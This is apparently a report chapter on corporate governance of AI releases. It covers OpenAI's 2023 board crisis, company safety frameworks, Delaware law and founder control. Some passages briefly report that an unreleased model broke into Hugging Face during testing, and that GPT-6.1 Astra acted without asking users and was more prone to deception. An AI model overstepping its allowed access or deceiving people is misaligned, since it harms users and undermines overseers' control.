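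Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and SFist (2026) reported that Molo was preparing the appeal. Goldman writes that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported on 10 July that he had won an order that could lead the court to consider them. Those claims concern the companies' alliance, so they are unlikely to resolve the GPT-4 Turbo dispute.

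### The dismissal

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The last four voted to dismiss Altman. They had the legal power to do so, and he did not have enough votes to stop them. He has repeatedly said that he does not directly own shares in OpenAI.

The directors' grievances went well beyond GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns," including lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from other senior managers. Shivon Zilis, another former director, who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that when ChatGPT launched a year earlier, the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times. Even where no rule requires its approval, a board is poorly placed to supervise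 a company if it doesn't hear about the company's most important product before launch.

The directors prepared in secret. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The fear was plausible. That October Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board. Sutskever thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported her removal. The article was an ordinary reason to want her gone, but her departure would also have removed the director who had caught the false statement of December 2022.

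The directors' secrecy left the staff and Microsoft unprepared for the decision. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026), another copy of a Verge report, calls the announcement "strikingly vague." Few people outside the board could judge whether Altman's conduct justified his dismissal.

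The reversal took less than a week:

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The directors dismiss Altman, take the board's chair from Brockman and name Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Sunday 19 | Talks on Altman's return fail. The directors replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. |
| Monday 20 | Satya Nadella announces that Microsoft will hire Altman and Brockman. Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them. |
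| Wednesday 22 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board. |

### How the staff and Microsoft reversed it

More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman and Brockman back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs in the new unit Altman was to lead.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign believable. Employees who resign en masse usually lose something, but these could have kept working with their colleagues and Altman at the company whose computers OpenAI already used. The directors would have been left with a charity that had a legal claim to the models but hardly anyone to work on them. GZERO Media attributes Altman's return to pressure from both the staff and Microsoft.

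It is hard to say how much loyalty motivated the employees who signed the letter. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a sale of staff shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some may have signed because everyone around them had. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This is secondhand, so it is weak evidence that the calls took place, though it would not be surprising if a dismissed chief executive called his colleagues to complain.

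The most telling signatures were those of Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the case against Altman. Sutskever had also written the memo and voted for the dismissal. When Altman messaged Murati during the crisis to ask how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. A person can believe that the chief executive misstated a lawyer's advice and still think that punishing him is not worth losing the company.

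The directors and the executives also disagreed about what the board was for. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that, at that moment, the answer was "definitely 'No.'" Toner's position is a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, because a charity meant to make AI safe for humanity might do better to close than to do harm, but it was unlikely to persuade several hundred people to come to work on Monday.

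### Whether a better-run board could have won

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. On this view, the power to dismiss was sound, but the directors used it badly. They could have commissioned an investigation first, spoken to Kwon themselves, warned Microsoft and published specific findings. The staff would have found documented evidence of a false statement about a safety review much harder to discount than a vague sentence about candor.

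This argument has some merit, but each of those steps would have given Altman more time to organize support or change the board. A careful inquiry takes weeks and involves many people, some of whom would probably have told him. Better evidence also would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's offer. With better preparation, the directors might have held out, though it seems more likely that they would have won better terms.

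The directors who had dismissed Altman did win some terms. D'Angelo, who was one of them, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

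This was replacement one level above the DSB. Directors who could punish a chief executive for misleading the DSB lost their positions, though Altman did not remove the DSB's own members. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified about India, told the jury that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Any approver at OpenAI who considered refusing Altman something in 2024 knew that the last people to confront him had lost their positions.

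Dismissal was also a crude penalty for a false statement about a review. Such an offense calls for a measure that a board can impose routinely, without bringing down the company. For instance, the directors could have ordered the DSB to report to them directly, or barred managers from announcing exemptions on its behalf. Altman might have resisted those measures too, but several hundred employees would hardly have threatened to resign over them.

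### The WilmerHale review

The new board gave the investigation to the law firm WilmerHale, and Taylor and Summers supervised it. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and current executives. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

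Those two findings are compatible, because a board may usually dismiss a chief executive for losing its trust, even when nothing he did would have obliged it to. According to OpenAI's summary, a breakdown in trust caused the dismissal, not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The previous directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement, and three new directors joined with him.

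The finding on safety matches Murati's description of her own complaint. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because trust broke down partly over what Altman had said about safety reviews. A reviewer could accurately classify a false statement about the DSB as a matter of candor without mentioning safety.

The review had better access than any journalist, and WilmerHale had its own reputation to protect. But its client was a board that existed because Altman had come back, and OpenAI published only a summary, which does not mention GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyers may well have asked Kwon what he told Altman and compared his answer with the screenshots, but the public has not seen the result.

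## What AI companies' own rules say about who can overrule whom

OpenAI's published rules let the chief executive release a model against the advice of the company's safety advisers, although the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's equivalent policy required a second executive to agree. Other large developers mostly name a committee or a group of senior staff, without explaining what happens if the chief executive disagrees with it.

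Companies publish these rules in frontier safety policies or frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists oversight arrangements and a procedure for updating the policy among the features these policies share. Both affect whether the rules bind a chief executive, who may find it easier to change a rule than to break it.

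### OpenAI's first framework and its two committees

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's return. The framework restricted the release and further development of risky models and set up a Safety Advisory Group of staff, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The group made recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the decisions. The board could hold back a model even if leadership had deemed it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

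The first framework also had a fixed limit. Staff scored each model's risk after adding safeguards, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below, as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* explained in February 2025. It could continue developing models that scored "high" or below. A fixed limit is harder for a chief executive to bypass than advice, because releasing a "high" model would require changing the score or the rule.

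In May 2024 OpenAI's board added a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on "critical safety and security decisions." The committee had four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman) and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine were therefore Altman or people who worked for him, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

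The announcement came less than two weeks after OpenAI dissolved the safety research team that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that Altman's oversight of the committee could attract scrutiny. Companies have ordinary reasons to include a chief executive, who knows the company's plans and has to carry out the committee's recommendations. But in a dispute over a release, Altman would have been advising the board on his own proposal.

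OpenAI removed Sam Altman from its safety committee that September. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the new committee, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. The committee gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

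This was a large improvement, but a power to delay is weaker than an approval rule, because a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. The committee can only delay a release if it learns about it in time. OpenAI's directors heard about the GPT-4 test in India too late to delay it.

### The chief executive's final word

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025. It covers risks of "severe harm," which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development if it reaches "Critical."

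A decision about a release goes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads both. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes.
3. "OpenAI Leadership," defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
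4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The third step lets the chief executive disregard the second almost entirely. Leadership can accept whatever risk remains, and it can decide without the advisers taking part. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'" The framework would permit Altman to release a model that the group had advised against, and arguably to release one without asking the group.

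Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can stop what the approvers accepted and permit what they refused. A stricter design would give the chief executive only the first power, a *one-way veto*.

Leadership also appoints every member of the group that advises it, and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says this is to balance experience with fresh perspectives, which is sensible enough, but it also lets a chief executive replace an awkward adviser by waiting for the term to end.

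OpenAI's framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a High model is released. This standard applies to everyone, including the chief executive, who also decides whether a model meets it. A chief executive who released a model despite believing its safeguards were inadequate would break the rule, but one who believed they were adequate and overruled advisers who disagreed would not.

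Changes to the framework follow the same route. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it publicly acknowledges the change. The last condition is probably the most useful, because outsiders can tell whether the company has met it.

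Employees provide a similar check inside the company, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Altman could overrule the advisers, but he would find it hard to hide that from the staff. Any OpenAI chief executive has reason to care what the staff think, since most employees threatened to quit in November 2023 after the board fired Altman.

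The board's power to reverse a decision is more substantial, because the directors don't need Altman's permission to use it. However, the directors might learn of a decision too late to prevent harm. Although OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes," the section on decision-making sets no deadline for telling the directors that leadership has rejected the advisers' recommendation. If Altman released a model whose safeguards the advisers had found inadequate, and the committee heard two days later, the board could still order the company to withdraw the model, but two days of use might already have done the damage.

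The framework's description of who decides also leaves out the DSB, although OpenAI told senators in 2024 that the DSB would approve some releases. The DSB may still operate under the two companies' separate agreement, but anyone reading the 2025 framework would conclude that nobody outside OpenAI has to agree to a release.

### The rewriting of the framework in 2026

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework on who decides about releases, so the chief executive kept the final decision.

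The advisers, several department heads or the executive leadership can propose amendments to the new document, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes them with reasons within 30 days. Presenting changes to the directors on the committee is a weaker requirement than asking them to approve the changes.

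OpenAI lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It doesn't specify whether the chief executive also needs a second person's approval. That is the most important detail for anyone worried that a company's own leader might misuse a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes. An upcoming model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that second model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.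 Approvers would have underestimated it too, since they depend on what the staff have measured.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. The post still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework, which OpenAI had expected to revise before any model reached that level. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training in August and described stronger safeguards in September, so it may well have complied. But under the same text, the decision on whether those safeguards were enough was up to Altman or his designee.

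The rewriting was still under way at the end of that month. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards. That would move the check to a stage before release. The requirement would bind the chief executive only if someone else had to accept the documentation.

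A chief executive can also weaken advisers without changing any rule, by reorganizing the staff who supply their evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, the reorganization could have had an innocent purpose.

### Anthropic's second signature

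Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide together whether to proceed. Before proceeding, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

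On paper, this binds the chief executive more tightly in two respects than OpenAI's framework does. Dario Amodei needed the officer's agreement and could not rewrite the policy alone. The directors and the trust also learned of a decision before the company acted on it, so they had a chance to object.

The value of the second signature depends on who gives it. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. A co-founder is much harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, and his resignation over safety would be a serious embarrassment. But Kaplan had built the company with Amodei for years and shared his interest in its success. The two would probably agree on most releases, so the arrangement protects better against a reckless chief executive than against a mistake that both founders make.

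Board approval also doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. The company made this change openly and through its proper procedure, without having to overrule any approver. It argued that stopping on its own while rivals continued would do little good.

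Another weak point is that whoever decides when a threshold has been crossed also decides when the stricter rules begin. Anthropic's policy has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate that progress at the company had sharply accelerated, and it considered Anthropic's August risk report an understatement. The announcement counts in Anthropic's favor, since the policy allows it to act on expectations.

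### The companies compared

The remaining companies' rules are less specific. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers decisions to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Meta's Frontier AI Framework mentions senior decision-makers, and xAI's Risk Management Framework mentions "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

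The table compares how companies designed their rules, using the 2025 versions. Companies revise these texts often, and some have done so since, so the table does not show every rule in force in December 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Can the chief executive proceed against a refusal? | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints the approvers or advisers | Who can amend the rule |
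|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Yes | Board | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee, after advice; board may reverse |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not if the officer refuses | Board, under its general powers | Unspecified | Board, after consulting the trust |
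| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Company, after review by its chief responsible AI officer |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
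| xAI | Risk owners | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

A gap in the table does not mean that a company has no rules on the question. Its board can normally overrule management whether or not this is in its safety policy, and it may have unpublished internal rules. But if the policy does not cover the question, staff who want to refuse a chief executive have no text to cite. OpenAI looks worse than Google DeepMind in the fourth column partly because it was more candid.

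### Who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra?

These texts show who is allowed to overrule whom, but they are poor evidence of what happens in practice. A chief executive who is free to ignore advisers might always follow them, and one who needs a second signature might always get it. Finding out what happens requires looking at actual decisions, and the best-known recent one is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

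The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to an extract in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did poorly on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models.

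Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reports that Jain described the problem as a trade-off, because OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its instructions but did not give up lazily at the first difficulty. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision not to release the model to concerns that the company's researchers had voiced.

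Nobody has publicly identified an executive who still wanted to release the product after the test results came in. Neither Sunil nor Jackson reports a dispute, a vote by the Safety Advisory Group or any use of the directors' power to delay. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designee. Altman had recently supported Amodei's call for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, so he is unlikely to have opposed the cancellation. He could, however, have favored caution in general and still wanted to release this product.

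The October date shows that someone at OpenAI had certainly wanted the model released. The news came out on the eve of the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit for accepting those consequences, and this seems right. The company changed a commercial plan because of its test results, which wouldn't have happened if its safety process existed only for show.

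However, the public account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Reece presumes that the company coordinated the Journal's article to lower expectations before the conference. OpenAI had little reason to mention an argument between its executives, so there may have been one. On the available evidence, the safety staff and the leadership agreed, so the case doesn't show whether the safety staff would have won a disagreement.

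### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, eleven days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

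The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

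Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share some information the company considers sensitive, and it may be unclear when doing so breaks the policy. OpenAI is entitled to dismiss people who disclose secrets without permission, and safety staff should not be exempt. But if the rules for permitted sharing are vague, managers can enforce the policy against critics and overlook the same conduct in others. The messages to METR and the investigation's findings would do much to settle what happened. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would make the next dispute easier to judge.

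On the present evidence, this is a disputed dismissal of safety staff, and it does not prove that OpenAI removes approvers who refuse. There is no public evidence that any of the three had a formal say over a release, or that they lost their jobs for opposing one. The dismissals happened close to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing links the two events.

It does show that people at OpenAI whose work is to find problems can lose their jobs in a dispute over how they communicated about that work. Colleagues may see this as a warning, whatever the company intended. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who is thinking of opposing Altman is also an employee, and his office can decline to renew the member's one-year term. The outside directors on the Safety and Security Committee don't work for him, so their independence depends on who can remove them from the board.

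## Who has legal authority over a chief executive or founder

Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies, a chief executive has only the powers that the board of directors delegates. The board can therefore let the chief executive run the company but require an outside director's signature before a new model is released. A chief executive who releases the model without that signature has exceeded their authority. But shareholders normally choose the directors, and some founders hold most of the votes.

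Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation, a founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Section 142 leaves the duties of officers, including the chief executive, to the board's resolutions and the company's bylaws, or internal rules. Neither section gives a chief executive a right to release a product. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning quotes a model statute that many other states follow, which has similar wording about boards.

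Courts rarely interfere with how a board uses this power. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a state guide, describes how courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. This deference protects a board that adopts a strict approval rule at some cost to profits, but it applies equally if the board drops the rule a year later.

### When the company has to honor a forbidden deal

A chief executive who breaks an internal limit may still legally bind the company. Lawyers distinguish *actual authority*, which is what the company has allowed an officer to do, from *apparent authority*, which is what an outsider can reasonably believe the officer may do, given how the company has presented the officer.

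Suppose a board resolves that no customer may use an unreleased model without the safety committee's consent. The chief executive then signs a contract giving early access to a hospital chain that does not know about the resolution. Chief executives routinely sign contracts with customers, so a court could well hold the company to this one. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and the company could sue them for its losses, but the company would still have to perform the contract or pay for breaking it.

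A company can reduce this risk by telling outsiders about the limit. If its standard contract states that early access needs a second signature from a named committee, a customer cannot reasonably believe that the chief executive's signature alone is enough. This works for contracts, but not for irreversible acts. If the chief executive sends a model's weights to another company, a court may order their return but cannot be sure that no copies remain.

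### Thirteen shares out of a hundred

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder, who is also the chief executive, owns 13 shares with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 87, with one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 59.9%, which is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote.

The founder could keep control with even less. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, owning just over one share in eleven gives the founder a majority of the votes. These shares usually drop to one vote when their owner sells them, so a founder who held 13 of 100 shares and sold three would have 100 votes out of 190, or 52.6%. Selling a fourth would leave the founder with 90 out of 181, just under half.

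Suppose a five-member board has resolved that two outside directors must approve every new model. If they refuse one, the founder has to accept the decision as chief executive but can remove both directors as a shareholder, because section 141(k) normally lets holders of a majority of the votes remove a director with or without cause. The founder can then elect two replacements, who approve the model or vote with the other directors to repeal the resolution. If the charter lets shareholders act by written consent, the founder can replace the directors without a meeting.

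When a founder replaces directors who have refused a request, every step can be lawful. The new directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they could also refuse, but the founder will presumably consider that before choosing them.

A staggered board slows a founder who wants to replace the directors. Only a third of the seats come up for election each year, and shareholders can usually remove a director mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Replacing a majority then takes two annual meetings. Companies mostly adopted staggered boards to deter hostile takeovers, but the delay would also let the directors' refusal of a founder's request stand for some time.

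### Where to write the rule

The force of a rule such as "no release without the safety committee's consent" depends heavily on which document contains it. The table covers the case in which the founder holds 59.9% of the votes and the charter has no unusual terms.

| Where the rule is | Who can repeal it | Who can sue over a breach | Can the founder lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management policy | The chief executive, unless the board has reserved the power | The company, if the breach also violates an officer's duties | Yes, as chief executive |
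| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | Yes, by replacing directors |
| Bylaw | A majority of shareholders' votes, and often the board too | Shareholders | Yes, by voting |
| Charter | The board and a majority of shareholders' votes | Shareholders | Yes, after replacing any directors who object |
| Contract with a shareholder | The company and that shareholder together | That shareholder | Not if the shareholder is independent |
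| Separate class of shares | As for the charter, plus the consent of the class | Holders of the class | Not if the holder is independent |

A hired chief executive with few votes could lift only the management policy. A board resolution is probably enough to bind such a person, and it is easy to pass. The lower rows matter mainly for founders.

A charter can also require more than a simple majority to change a rule. If amending the rule took two-thirds of all votes, the founder would need 145 of the 217 and would have to persuade the holders of 15 more. Delaware law does not let a simple majority delete such a requirement. However, the requirement protects only the wording of the rule. A founder who cannot delete "no release without the safety committee's consent" may still be able to change who sits on the committee.

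Someone other than the founder therefore has to choose the approvers. The holders of a separate class of shares can do that, because a charter can give one class, even a single share, the right to elect particular directors. Ordinary shareholders then cannot remove those directors without cause, however many votes they have.

### The Moelis contract

The law on contracts that require a shareholder's consent developed in a case where that shareholder was the founder. Ken Moelis held 96.8% of the votes when he took his investment bank public in 2014. He also had an agreement with the company that stopped its board from taking major actions without his approval, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He hardly needed the agreement at first because he had so many votes. But such a contract lets a founder block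 the board without having to replace directors, and it can remain in force after the founder has sold enough shares to lose a majority.

A pension fund bought shares that November and sued over the agreement in March 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the fund because Section 141(a) gives the management of a company to its board, and directors who need a shareholder's approval for most important decisions are no longer managing it. The section allows exceptions in the charter, so Moelis could have obtained much the same powers there instead of in an ordinary contract.

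The legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or future shareholder not to take specified actions without the consent of that shareholder or someone else. The company must get something of value in return, and the contract may not do anything that a charter could not lawfully do.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the fund had waited about nine years to sue. The court applied laches, a doctrine that bars claims brought after unreasonable delay (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Laches can bar a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. To decide which kind the agreement was, the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to do the same thing (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026,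 *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*). The company could have used its charter, so the agreement was only voidable.

Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid or address the substance of the new Section 122(18). The section therefore remains in force, and the validity of older contracts is still unsettled. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the ruling on delay will make it harder in practice for shareholders to challenge such agreements. A founder with a consent contract is thus fairly well protected.

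A company could use the same device to constrain its founder by selling one share to an independent safety foundation and promising not to release any model above a certain capability without the foundation's written consent. The promise would still bind the company if the founder later replaced the whole board. The foundation could ask a court to stop a release, but the court might award only money unless the contract clearly provided for an order blocking it. No AI developer seems to have announced such a contract.

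Founders can also bind themselves. In another case, the Court of Chancery held that a founder's right to approve major transactions in advance violated section 141(a). The opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, describes a second agreement, signed after the suit began, in which the founder promised to consent whenever members of a board committee found an action to be in the company's best interests. An approval rule for dangerous models could use the same method, but the committee would need the power to compel the founder to refuse an action rather than consent to it.

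### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has used a separate class of shares. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with profit. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors under terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

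Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, uses slightly narrower wording, a "sole power to appoint and power to remove." This doesn't settle whether other shareholders can also remove a director, but even if they can, they could not appoint an obedient replacement.

The OpenAI Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares, which the company's charter protects. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement, quotes the charter's limits on issuing more Class N stock and on giving other shares a vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B stock. The charter also limits amendments that would disproportionately affect Class N stock. Without these limits, a majority of the company's board could dilute the Foundation's vote by creating new shares.

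The agreements also strengthen the Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release," in the words Transformer quotes. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had first proposed only that directors balance those interests against safety and security, as Not For Private Gain pointed out after the restructuring. A director who votes to stop a profitable model therefore has a clear legal defense.

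Sam Altman has no block of votes like the founder with 13 shares, so legally he is a hired chief executive. However, Transformer reported that the Foundation's board and the company's board were virtually identical, and that the Foundation's members largely deferred to Altman. If so, the Foundation's directors would be supervising themselves, and would be unlikely to block their own decision to drop a safety rule at the company. The terms that the attorneys general obtained are useful in this situation because a public official can object even when everyone on both boards agrees.

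The Foundation's board, like most nonprofit boards, chooses its own new members. Altman therefore has no legal power to dismiss Zico Kolter for refusing to approve a model, though he could try to persuade a majority of the directors to do it. Directors with full legal power over a chief executive can still lose to him, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Separate classes of shares also divide control between Anthropic's founders and the trust, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust's Class T stock lets it elect some directors and remove them, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Once Anthropic lists on the stock market, the founders' majority will come from a single Class F share, held by a company they own. The share also carries a vote on the remaining directors.

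No founder controls the Class F share alone. Dario Amodei needs three of the other six founders to agree with him on how to vote it. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the seven cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three remaining founders for 90 days. Even if all seven agree, they cannot use it to remove a director whom the trust elected.

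*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a study of the charter in force before the listing, reports that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This gives them separate protection from Amodei, who under the published rules cannot decline to renew an awkward trustee's term, whereas Altman's office can do so with OpenAI's safety advisers.

However, the trust can lose its majority when a seat is empty. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have carried a decision against all the trust's directors if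 the other two shareholder-chosen directors supported him. There is no report that he did. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

Accounts differ on whether the trust itself can block decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that it could block important ones. But loops found only a duty to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reads the registration statement as denying the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust probably works mainly through the directors it elects, so it is better placed to replace a board that tolerates dangerous releases than to stop an individual release.

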